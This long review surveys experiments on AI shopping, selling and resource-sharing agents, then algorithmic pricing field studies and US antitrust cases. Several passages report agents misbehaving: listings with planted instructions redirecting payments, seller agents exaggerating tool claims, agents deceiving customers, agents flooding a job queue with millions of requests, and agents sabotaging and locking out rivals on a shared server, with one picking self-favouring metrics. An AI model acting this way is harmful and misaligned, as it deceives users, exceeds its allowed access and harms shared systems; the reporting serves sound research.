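*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study from Microsoft, simulates a whole market. Customers' agents search for a restaurant or a building contractor, question the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wants particular items and features, such as outdoor seating. An order is worth twice the items' usual price to the customer if it meets every requirement, and nothing otherwise. For example, a customer who pays $18 for a meal that usually costs $20 gains $22 if it meets every requirement and loses $18 if it doesn't.

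The customers' agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for businesses that respond first, though it was smaller for some models. For example, when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor, it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5. If customers use agents like these, a restaurant could gain more by replying faster than by improving its food or cutting its prices.

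Taking the first offer harms a customer only when a later one would have been better, and the tests with longer search results suggest that this happens. When the number of results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with more options started talking to unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business on the list, but this did not lead to better choices.

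Those models are now at least a year old. More recently, *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between New York hotels, once in each order. Five small open models booked whichever hotel came first in 88–100% of cases. The other 23 responded to the hotels' features, although some still favoured one position. Unlike in the first-offer test, the models saw all the options at once and never had to decide whether to wait for another offer.

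An agent that reads every option can still spend more than a particular customer would want. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Phi-4 Mini gave far more weight to quality, so its customers were not simply overcharged, but a guest who wanted the cheapest acceptable room would have paid extra for the model's preference. Kireyev points out that a platform could tailor its rankings and prices to the agent that is shopping.

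### What a sentence in a listing is worth

A seller can influence an agent with a single sentence. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much such a sentence is worth in money. They showed a model two matched products and added a sentence to one of them, such as a claim that it was popular or running out. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Six of the sentences ranged in value from 1.6% to 21.4% of the product's price, or about $1 to $15 on $70 headphones, even though each won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal.

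Some of this premium may be reasonable, since a truthful claim about popularity gives the buyer information. Other sentences add no information, yet the models paid one of the largest premiums for a product described as kept by nine out of ten buyers over one described as returned by one in ten, which means the same thing. The experiment covered seven models and 113,472 trials, but GPT-4o served as the main reference, and newer models may respond differently.

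Sellers can find effective wording without knowing why it works. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) gave a seller's agent data on competitors' sales and asked it to improve a product description. One round of edits raised the product's market share by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the buying agent's model. The gain was significant in only a quarter of the experiments.

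Position on the page also affected the agents' choices. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row, and telling an agent to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect. An update had switched Gemini's preference from the bottom row to the top, so a seller might have to find a new tactic after every update.

### When the platform profits too

A marketplace decides which products an agent sees first, and it may sell the best positions. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated a platform and six sellers that each learned separately to profit from a biased shopping agent. The platform controlled rankings and badges, while the sellers chose how heavily to optimise their descriptions and how much to bid for prominence. The collusion is "vertical" because a platform and its sellers are at different levels of the supply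 chain, unlike rival shops.

The platform and sellers used Q-learning, and the shopping agent was a fixed formula with biases based on earlier measurements, including those of Allouah and colleagues. None of them used a language model. Consumer surplus in the table is the chosen product's quality minus its price.

| Who adapts to the agent's biases | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | – |
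| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When only the sellers adapted, shoppers gained, because the platform still ranked products by quality and the better sellers had higher margins to spend on promotion. When the platform adapted as well, sellers of poor products could buy the positions that the agent favoured, and the worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%. This is closer to exploitation than to tacit collusion in the usual sense, because prices in the model never change and no participant has to be deterred from defecting.

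Affonso stresses that the joint harm of 37.1% is more than double the sum of the two separate effects, 17.4%. This comparison is less reliable than the joint result because, under the paper's payoff formula, the platform earns money only from sellers' bids. Sellers bid nothing in the platform-only case, so the platform had no profit to learn from.

The simulated agent gives position and badges far more weight than quality, so it does well in the fair market mainly because the platform puts the best product at the top. With the biases removed, the published formula gives a surplus of only about 0.14, lower than in the exploited market, because the agent would then choose almost at random. Removing a bias therefore helps shoppers only if their agent can also judge quality.

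The ranking rule had the largest effect. Sellers' promotion still benefited shoppers when Affonso fixed the weight of paid bids at two-thirds or less, but promotion reduced consumer surplus by 69% when ranking depended on bids alone. The sharp threshold may be specific to this model. Human oversight reduced the loss, but consumer surplus was still 15% lower when shoppers overrode half of the agent's choices.

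### False claims and planted instructions

Sellers can also lie. Bansal and colleagues let some businesses add invented credentials, false claims of popularity, alarming stories about competitors, or text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although the strongest planted instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable, and planted instructions often redirected all of their payments to the dishonest business.

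More capable models recognise crude manipulation more often, but a modest, plausible exaggeration contains no sign of manipulation for them to detect. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied a market for software tools that retrieve data from Amazon or Instagram. For each site, ten tools competed to answer 360 questions, and buyers chose between them by reading descriptions of up to 300 characters. The researchers ran every tool in advance, so they knew which claims were true. Each seller's agent saw a sample of its tool's real output and was told only to get the tool selected more often, with no mention of honesty or exaggeration.

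Sellers based on each of the five models tested began to exaggerate what their tools could do. With four of the models the exaggeration was mild, and buyers still found tools that worked. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, about half of the claims went beyond the evidence the seller had seen, and sellers copied the most popular descriptions until the tools looked alike. Buyers' success on Amazon questions then fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random.

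The buyers in that market used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, much newer models than those in *Magentic Marketplace*. They chose the first tool on the list 8–25% of the time when the descriptions were informative and 61–79% of the time when the descriptions were alike. Lies that make descriptions alike can therefore restore a position bias that a capable model otherwise largely avoids.

The Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly when one sentence was added telling them to claim only what their tool returned. But a seller that profits from exaggeration has little reason to add that sentence. Tang and colleagues propose that platforms display records of what each tool has returned. Their buyers had no such records, no ratings and no memory of earlier purchases, so exaggeration should do less harm in a market with a working reputation system.

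### Deceptive bargaining

An agent can also deceive the party it is negotiating with. Tang and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which models had an incentive to mislead the customer they served but no instruction to do so. Some models deceived the customer and others almost never did. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), buyers learned a product's quality only after paying, and their instructions warned them that advertisements might be misleading. The sellers advertised high quality and shipped low quality, according to Tang and colleagues' summary.

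Agents' false statements are not always bargaining tactics. In *Project Deal*, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog blamed its slow replies on having just moved house. Anthropic suspects that the model was imitating a person chatting online. Nobody lost money, but an invented deadline or rival offer would look no different to the other agent.

### Finding the unreliable scout

In August 2026, alongside its experiment on sellers with a private channel, Anthropic tested whether an agent can work out for itself that a source is lying. In each episode, a listener agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it cannot observe. It relies on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate about facts that matter to the decision, and nobody warns the listener that any source might be unreliable.

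The overlap makes detection possible. If two scouts report that a road is fast and a third reports that it is slow, the listener can't be sure who is wrong. But if the third keeps contradicting the others, the listener should start to ignore it. Anthropic compared the models with a policy that trusted every report and with one that excluded the liar as soon as the contradictions exposed it.

Claude Mythos 5 kept its accuracy near 0.85 as the scout lied more often, while the Claude Sonnet models fell to 0.62. Newer models generally came closer to the better policy. The test included only Claude models, so it does not rank developers against each other.

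An agent that dismissed every unusual claim would be safer from the lying scout but would fail in a second experiment. Anthropic gave each of four agents some facts about a choice, such as whom to hire. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. The group could succeed only if agents shared what they knew and the others believed them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

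The scout test is also easier than many purchases, because the listener can compare several sources many times. A shopper's agent that deals with a seller once and has only the seller's word about the product will find no contradictions.

### When agents leave buyers better off

Most of these losses are measured against a better agent or a more honest market, so a buyer can incur them and still gain from having an agent. Suppose someone values a lamp at $30, and a weaker agent pays $22.45 for it where a stronger one would have paid $20. The buyer is still $7.55 better off, and might never have found the lamp without an agent. When Anthropic asked participants, 46% said they would pay for a service like *Project Deal*.

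Bansal and colleagues also found large benefits. With ordinary search, agents based on the leading models did better for customers than a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right items, without information about its other features. When the search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

In a 2025 field experiment by Lu and colleagues, a digital assistant showed real shoppers the full price, including fees that sellers usually reveal late in a purchase. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) reports that the assistant eliminated most of the overcharge caused by this late disclosure. The experiment could not show what would happen once sellers adapted.

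Huang and Xiao simulated a car-rental market with language models as renters, assistants and sellers. Half of the 200 renters received an assistant that could cancel an unwanted add-on before a deadline. When sellers did not react, assistants saved their users $13.70 per rental day. When sellers did react, they cut fees and raised the daily rate, which reduced the saving to $8.70. About $5 of this came from lower bills. The rest came from completing bookings, since unassisted renters who failed to finish theirs had to pay for taxis.

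There was no clear evidence that renters without an assistant paid for everyone else's savings. Their spending rose by $0.38 a day, with a 95% confidence interval from −$0.60 to $1.30. The first ten simulated markets had suggested an increase of $1.71, but 20 further markets did not confirm it. The result depended on the sellers. When fixed rules replaced the language models, unassisted renters paid $3.60 more, although they had been paying about as much in fees before the assistants were introduced.

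The dollar amounts are unlikely to carry over to real renters, because the simulated renters read the small print on 82.5% of days, whereas field tracking found that 1% or less of shoppers open a licence agreement. The more transferable finding is that reading the small print was not enough, since unassisted renters cancelled the add-on in time on 36% of rentals, compared with 97% for renters with an assistant.

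Easier search and better-informed search can also have different effects in theory. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models shoppers who inspect businesses and leave feedback for later shoppers. In the model, easier search improves shoppers' long-run outcomes. More detailed inspection can worsen them if the platform records that a business failed to meet a shopper's needs but not why. For example, a caterer that was fully booked on one date would look the same as one that cannot handle a common allergy, so later shoppers' agents may stop considering the fully booked caterer.

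Lucier and colleagues show, in an extension where businesses set their own prices, that more detailed inspection can also weaken price competition. If an agent finds that only one caterer can serve a guest's diet, that caterer has no rival to undercut.

Agents should therefore help buyers most with standard goods that several shops sell at a full price the agent can check before paying. A shop that overcharged an agent for ordinary headphones would lose the sale to another shop, however well it bargained. Exploitation is more likely to outweigh the benefits for one-off goods such as a used bike, for goods with qualities that nobody can verify in advance, and on platforms that rank products by payment alone. Sellers can also make a simple purchase harder for agents. Huang and Xiao found that the success rate with an assistant fell from 97% to at most 13% when cancelling the add-on required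 a phone call.

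## Experiments with shared and limited capacity

Agents can harm one another's principals without bargaining or lying if they take too much of a resource they all need. To test whether language-model agents show more restraint than the commons and contest models assume, researchers have had groups of them share a fish stock, an energy reserve, a job queue or a server.

### Five agents and a lake

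The best-known test is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents, all copies of one model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and at the same time. The catches then become public, and the agents discuss them. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below five tons, it collapses for good.

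Each agent can safely catch 10 tons a month, because the 50 tons left in the lake double to 100 by the next month. If each catches 15 tons, only 50 tons are available the following month. If each catches 20 tons, the lake is empty. Over the 12 months of a run, an agent in a group that keeps to 10 tons each catches 120 tons, six times as much as one in a group that empties the lake in the first month.

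GovSim has two other settings with the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds decide how many sheep to put on a shared pasture, and in the other, factory owners decide how much to produce beside a river that their factories pollute. Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times across the three settings. GPT-4o sustained the resource for all 12 months in eight runs, Claude 3 Opus in seven, GPT-4-turbo in six, Qwen-110B in three and GPT-4 in one. The other eight models in the main comparison never sustained it for the full 12 months, and most usually exhausted it in the first month.

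The first-month collapses happened before any agent had seen what the others took. They therefore cannot be the result of the cascade Hammond and colleagues describe, in which one agent's overuse leads the others to take more.

Discussion helped the stronger models. When Piatti and colleagues removed it, agents overused the resource by 22% more. Groups also lasted four months longer on average when each agent's memory included a sentence saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. The paper calls this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" But the sentence also gave the agents the correct limit, so the improvement may have come more from being given the limit than from moral reasoning. Models asked to choose a catch on their own picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time.

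Even a successful group was vulnerable to a selfish newcomer. When an agent told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%.

### Changing the group or the story

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing test with a few newer models. DeepSeek-V3 kept the fish population alive for 12 months in every run and caught almost the maximum. Five GPT-4o-mini agents took exactly 20 tons each in the first month, which emptied the lake. With the universalization sentence, they lasted the full year.

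Groups that mixed models sustained the fish stock only if few members overfished. One GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents took too much at first, then cut its catch after the others proposed a limit, and the stock survived. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the stock survived in one of three runs, but with three such agents it collapsed in the first month. The other agents' model also mattered. When four GPT-4-turbo agents fished with one GPT-4o-mini agent, the stock collapsed in under four months on average.

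Curvo and colleagues also replaced the fishing story with one in which agents had to remove rubbish from a shared house before it became unlivable, but kept the mathematics the same. Eight of 11 models succeeded in every run, compared with three of the same 11 in the fishing version. Agents in the rubbish version often discussed taking turns, perhaps because their training data contain many examples of people sharing household chores. An agent's restraint in one setting is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another, even when the incentives are identical.

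### An energy reserve under pressure

More recent models can also exhaust a shared resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) puts four copies of a model in charge of four electricity users, who also produce some power. Each user needs 10 kWh at night and has 7.25 kWh left over from the day, so together they are 11 kWh short. They can draw on a shared reserve that holds up to 60 kWh and refills fastest when it is half full.

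The researchers varied only how fast the reserve refilled. They told each agent to keep its own electricity supply running and warned that heavy use of the reserve could reduce future capacity for everyone. The agents could not talk to each other or see each other's withdrawals. When power was scarce, they could still protect the reserve by switching off flexible appliances, contributing some of their daytime surplus or drawing less.

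The table shows how far the reserve fell below the half-full level on average, as a share of that level.

| Shortage compared with the fastest possible refill | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 110% | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 120% | 39% | 46% | 58% |

At 120%, the agents effectively emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even self-interested users would have preserved the reserve if they had a discount factor of 0.95 per round, while those with a factor of 0.90 would have drained it much as the agents did. The agents therefore behaved like impatient users, although they may instead have planned badly or misunderstood how the reserve refilled.

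Over 24 rounds, the four users bought only 17 to 40 kWh from the grid to cover shortages, about 2–4% of their total night-time demand. But more than 93% of those purchases came in the second half of the run, and the reserve was still almost empty at the end, so a longer run would have cost them more.

The researchers repeated the 120% condition with more reasoning effort. Gemini's shortfall dropped from 46% to 10%, while the results for GPT and Grok did not change significantly. All three models are cheaper or less capable than the leading models of late 2026, which might plan further ahead. Allowing the agents to talk might also have helped, as it did in GovSim.

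### When more capable agents do worse

A resource can also fail because too many agents request it at once. In the El Farol bar problem, an evening at the bar is enjoyable only if it is not too crowded. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) turns this into a test of access to limited capacity. In the main comparison, four agents decide each round whether to request one unit from a system that can supply two. An agent gains a point if it requests a unit and the system does not overload, or if it holds back and the system overloads. Otherwise it loses a point.

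If every agent flipped a coin to decide whether to make a request, three or more would do so in 31% of rounds. The system overloaded in 54% of rounds with smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in 72.5% with larger ones, such as GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mori and Johnson suggest that agents tend to act together when they reason alike from the same recent history, and that better pattern-matching makes this worse.

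The coin-flip benchmark is too demanding, however, because the scoring rule also penalises an agent for holding back when there is spare capacity. Self-interested players choosing at random would each settle on requesting about 65% of the time, which would overload the system in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models behaved much like these players, and only the larger ones did worse. Mori and Johnson add that other settings, including the agents' assigned personalities, differed between runs, so model size may not be the cause.

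Personality instructions greatly affected how often the system overloaded. With three agents and one unit, it overloaded in 25% of rounds when all the agents were told to be cautious and in 89% when they were told to be optimistic. But caution could also leave agents waiting a long time for a unit. Across all the experiments, about a quarter of the agents requested one in only a fifth of rounds, and their longest wait averaged 73.5 rounds. A system that never overloads may therefore still shut some users out.

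Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, ran a similar test with seven very small models, which were old text predictors rather than agents that follow instructions. Each forecast the next round's demand from a string of recent numbers, and a separate program turned the forecast into a decision. Mixing different models and letting them adapt increased overload when there was room for fewer than about half of them, and nearly eliminated it when there was plenty of room.

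Johnson recommends identical, simple software when capacity is scarce. But the simple agents in that comparison were set to request access at exactly the rate that matched average demand to capacity, so they did not have to find that rate themselves. The claim that some individuals "profit handsomely" from scarcity also needs care, because an agent counted as winning if it stayed out when the system overloaded. With one place for seven agents, the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds and the most successful type won 84% of the time. An agent that never requested access, and so never got a place, could have won 91.5% of the time.

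An older experiment on contributing to a shared fund gives similarly mixed evidence. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave each of seven agents 20 tokens a round. The fund multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally among its members, so the group did best if everyone contributed, but each agent did best by contributing nothing. Llama-3.3-70B, a non-reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

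More reasoning did not always reduce contributions. When OpenAI's o3-mini went from low to high reasoning effort, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, but its average payoff fell from 43.7 to 37.0 tokens, probably because the agents, which could pay to punish or reward each other, used punishment more. These experiments suggest that greater capability doesn't guarantee better sharing, but they do not establish that it generally makes sharing worse.

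### Flooding a job queue

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents quickly set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. At 30 requests a second, a single program would need about 22 hours to send that many.

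Nobody had asked the agents to attack the system. They were competing through their requests, as in the contest model. Shopping agents waiting for concert tickets to come back on sale might compete in the same way.

The result shows that ordinary instructions can lead agents to flood the system with requests. It is unclear how much useful work this prevented, because Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system could have handled, or how many it accepted when agents made fewer requests. The figures also come from one run, which may have been extreme.

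Anthropic suggests giving agents a shared forum where they could agree on rules, but says the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. Limiting each agent's requests would not require the agents to agree.

### Why similar agents choose the same tactic

In the same crowded queue, some people would probably wait, some would complain and a few would write a program to keep trying. Anthropic describes its agents as "low variance" by comparison. The agents' behaviour can be correlated even when they have thousands of options.

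Agents also made matching choices in other experiments in the same study. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their separate copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, more than half chose either a program that simulates light to draw images or a compiler that can translate its own source code. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

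If many agents each decide to contact a server 30 times a second, they can bring it down, though the same conformity is harmless when they only choose the same title. Conformity also removes a safeguard that human markets often have: only some people discover an aggressive tactic or are willing to use it. If one copy of a popular shopping agent finds that constant checking works, the other copies are likely to find it too.

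However, agents do not have to be similar to cause flooding. In the contest model, self-interested agents of any kind send too many requests. Anthropic did not compare its job-queue agents with a group built on several different models, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of conformity from that of the incentive to keep trying. Anthropic also expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different developers, but still to behave more alike than people do when they all face the same situation.

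### Three agents on one server

Agents can also try to take a resource for themselves. In another test, based on behaviour it had seen in real use, Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to rewrite a program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. Only one version could end up running, and no agent knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic observed the agents over four hours and repeated the test 120 times with each model.

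Every model tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. Without being instructed to, the agents sabotaged each other's work and protected their own, and in many runs one agent ended the conflict by shutting the others out.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked out its rivals, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or were among the dozens still unresolved when time ran out. Most runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models reached some kind of settlement within two hours.

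The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended, and Mythos-class agents often locked out the others before making peace. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model can take forceful action faster without being better at cooperation. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised, removed the harmful code and asked for a human to decide.

A truce between agents can also harm the users they represent. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program performed best, and the losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. In one of these runs, the winner had looked for performance measures that seemed neutral but favoured its own version. A user whose agent gave up this way would have lost to a better negotiator, much like the users of weaker bargaining agents in *Project Deal*.

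### How closely these experiments resemble markets

The lake and the energy reserve differ from most things on sale because overuse today reduces what is available later. A restaurant with 20 tables, for example, will still have 20 tables tomorrow however many people book tonight. The bar game and the job queue better represent the main danger in such a market, which is that agents take too much at once. The server conflict is further from ordinary commerce because each agent had enough control over the machine to exclude the others, and a shop would not normally give a customer's agent that access.

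Most of these tests also lack prices, which could discourage agents from taking more than they need. *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, an essay on matching markets such as dating, argues that agents can improve matches by drawing out what people want, but that prices will still be necessary once everyone has an agent. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* notes that two earlier simulated markets did not combine firm capacity limits with congestion prices and ratings earned through trade.

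Allocation rules can partly replace prices. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), five agents sought partners among five others, either by negotiating freely or under formal matching rules. The study concludes that designed rules are essential to preventing market failure. "Strategy-proof" rules, under which agents gain nothing by misstating their preferences, produced the outcomes closest to what the designers intended. However, some of the rules may have been too complicated for the agents to follow, and each agent could be matched with only one partner.

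None of these experiments lets an agent reserve capacity for free. To test this directly, researchers could ask many agents to arrange dinner in a town with too few tables, then count how many tables each agent booked and when it released the ones it didn't need.

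## Price data and court cases from real markets

Most evidence from real markets concerns pricing software that predates language-model agents. *AI and collusion* (2026), which the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published in March, cites two field studies of algorithmic pricing, one of German fuel stations and one of online sellers. Neither involves language models. The CMA relies on simulated markets for its evidence on language-model sellers, including the experiments by Fish and colleagues and Keppo and colleagues. The field studies show what happened when firms let faster software set prices, but an agent trained on text about price wars might behave differently.

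### Fuel stations in Germany

The most detailed field study is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024). German fuel stations report their price changes to a public database, which gave the researchers a full price record and lets every station see what its rivals charge. Vendors began selling self-learning pricing software widely in 2017, but nobody published a list of the stations that bought it.

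Assad and colleagues inferred which stations had adopted the software from their behaviour. They tracked how often each station changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and local weather. For each of these four markers, they found the week when the station's behaviour changed most sharply. A single change could have many causes, such as a new manager, so they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two markers changed within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software reached the market.

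The method can still misclassify stations. A chain that told its managers to check rivals' prices every hour might change two markers at once without buying any software.

A second problem is that stations chose whether to adopt the software. If a station bought it because its neighbourhood was becoming more profitable, its margin would have risen anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore turned to decisions made at brand headquarters, which might subsidise the software for all of a brand's stations whatever the local conditions. They could not observe these decisions directly, so they used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a substitute. This share is what economists call an instrumental variable, and the estimate relies only on the part of adoption that it predicts. The estimate would be wrong if brands changed something else about their pricing at the same time.

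Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's four authors, summarised the accepted version. Adoption raised a station's margin by roughly 15% on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where every station had adopted, compared with markets where none had. Margins did not rise where only some stations had adopted.

These percentages apply to the margin, which is much smaller than the price. If a station earns 10 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40, a 40% higher margin adds 4 cents, or about 3% of what the driver pays.

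Other figures circulate because the estimates changed between versions. A 2020 draft by Assad and colleagues gave 28% for two-station markets where both stations adopted algorithmic pricing, and Ershov's 2024 talk for the Marketing Science Institute gave 30% for markets with two or three stations.

In a draft from January 2021, Assad and colleagues reported that margins started to climb only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms, which they took as a sign that the algorithms were learning not to compete. A station that changed its price ten times a day would have made 3,650 changes in that year, less than 1% of the 850,000 periods that simulated Q-learning sellers needed. The commercial programs may have learned faster because they began with historical data. They may also have raised margins in a way that Q-learning does not capture.

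### What else could explain the higher margins?

Assad and colleagues found that adopting pricing software did not raise margins at stations with no local rival. This is evidence against better demand forecasts, the most obvious alternative to weaker competition as an explanation for higher margins. Software that detects when drivers are in a hurry can charge them more without a rival's cooperation, so better forecasts should have helped stations with no local rival too.

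Cost changes are a less likely explanation. The study measures margins, which do not rise when stations simply pass higher fuel costs on to drivers. A local change in other costs, such as wages, should also have affected stations that had not adopted.

It is harder to determine whether the algorithms were colluding. After every station in a market had adopted an algorithm, each became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Clark and Ershov compare this to punishing or matching a rival that undercuts. But a competitive station would also match cuts quickly to keep its customers, and nobody could force a real station to cut its price and observe how rivals responded, as in the simulations. Differences in how fast stations change their prices can raise prices without any threat, but this explanation fits the results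 less well because margins rose only where all the stations had adopted algorithms.

It is also unclear whether neighbouring stations used the same program. Harrington (2024) reports that software from one vendor, a2i Systems, was widely used in Germany. If rivals shared a vendor, its design could explain the higher margins. If they used different programs, the programs must have reached high prices by reacting to each other. Clark and Ershov propose that competition authorities take a census of fuel-pricing software to find out. They say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the brands or software firms.

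### Online shops

Brown and MacKay, in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for over-the-counter drugs at five large online retailers. Some retailers had technology that could change prices within hours, while others changed them about once a week. The faster retailers charged less for identical products.

That pattern fits the theory of unequal speed described earlier, but slow retailers could also have charged more because they had higher costs or more loyal customers. Brown and MacKay fitted a model to the market and estimated that pricing algorithms had raised markups noticeably, especially for retailers with better technology. The estimate depends on the model, since nobody can observe the same retailers without their algorithms.

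Musolff's 2025 study, the other field study on the CMA's list, covers sellers on Amazon. Many of them use programs that keep their price slightly below the cheapest rival's. Two such programs will push the price down to whatever minimum their owners have set. Some sellers avoid this with a rule that resets their price to a high level at night, when few people are shopping. If one seller jumps from $15 to $20, a rival programmed to stay one cent cheaper moves to $19.99, and both start the next day near $20. Prices rise even though neither program has learned anything and the second seller has made no agreement.

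Algorithms can also lower prices online. *Algorithms in the Marketplace*, a study of the Dutch and Belgian site Bol.com, found that prices were especially high where two algorithmic sellers faced few other competitors, but that algorithms reduced prices where there were many sellers. Sellers may automate the products where they face the most competition, which could explain part of the reduction.

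### Rents and shared software

Landlords' software could use information that fuel stations don't have. RealPage, a Texas company, sells programs that recommend rents for apartment buildings. According to the US Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of these programs, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, used confidential records from competing landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy.

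Calder-Wang and Kim studied how pricing software affects rents in 2024 and found evidence of both benefit and harm. Rents rose more in buildings with the software than in others when the local market was strong and fell more when it was weak, as one would expect from better forecasts. Anyone who compared rents only during a boom would therefore blame the software for increases caused by rising demand.

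To separate the effects of coordination and demand forecasting, Calder-Wang and Kim compared two models of landlords' behaviour. In the first, each company maximised its own profit. In the second, companies with the same software behaved as if they were maximising their joint profit. The second model fitted the data better and implied an average overcharge of about $25 a month per apartment. This test accounts for demand forecasting better than a before-and-after comparison does, but a mistake in the estimated demand or costs could make ordinary pricing look coordinated.

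National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* (2025) reports that RealPage's lawyer argued that using confidential data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. One reason this could be true is that tenants often pay less than the advertised rent, so a program that uses only advertised rents may recommend rents that are too high. But the Justice Department also objected to rules called guardrails, which overrode the program's normal calculation in ways that tended to raise rents, and better information would not explain those rules.

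### Why matching a rival's price is often legal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A firm that decides on its own to match a rival's public price has made no agreement. So if two headphone sellers' agents stop undercutting each other, with no contact except through prices, the sellers have probably not broken this law, even if shoppers pay $50 instead of $40.

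The rule exists partly because the alternative is hard to apply. A judge could hardly order a shop to ignore its competitor's prices. Clark and Ershov add that nobody can be certain that a high price results from collusion, and that a human manager's pricing rule is hidden in the manager's head. Authorities have therefore looked for communication between firms.

Plaintiffs rarely have direct evidence that rivals agreed to fix a price, such as a recording of a meeting. The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit explained in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026) that they can rely on circumstantial evidence, but similar prices alone are not enough. They also need "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, behaviour against a firm's own interest, or signs of a traditional conspiracy. Once they prove that competitors agreed to fix prices, they do not have to show that the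 agreement did harm. Courts judge most other restraints of trade under the "rule of reason", weighing harm against benefits.

Competing firms can coordinate prices through shared software instead of meeting. Lawyers picture such a scheme as a wheel, with the software company as the hub and its contracts with the firms as the spokes. The firms have fixed prices only if there is also a rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors themselves. Most of the recent American cases depend on what counts as evidence of that agreement.

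### Two rulings on the same hotel software

Two appeals courts have reached different results in cases about hotel-pricing software from one company, Cendyn. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. In July 2026, the Third Circuit revived a similar case against casino-hotels in Atlantic City.

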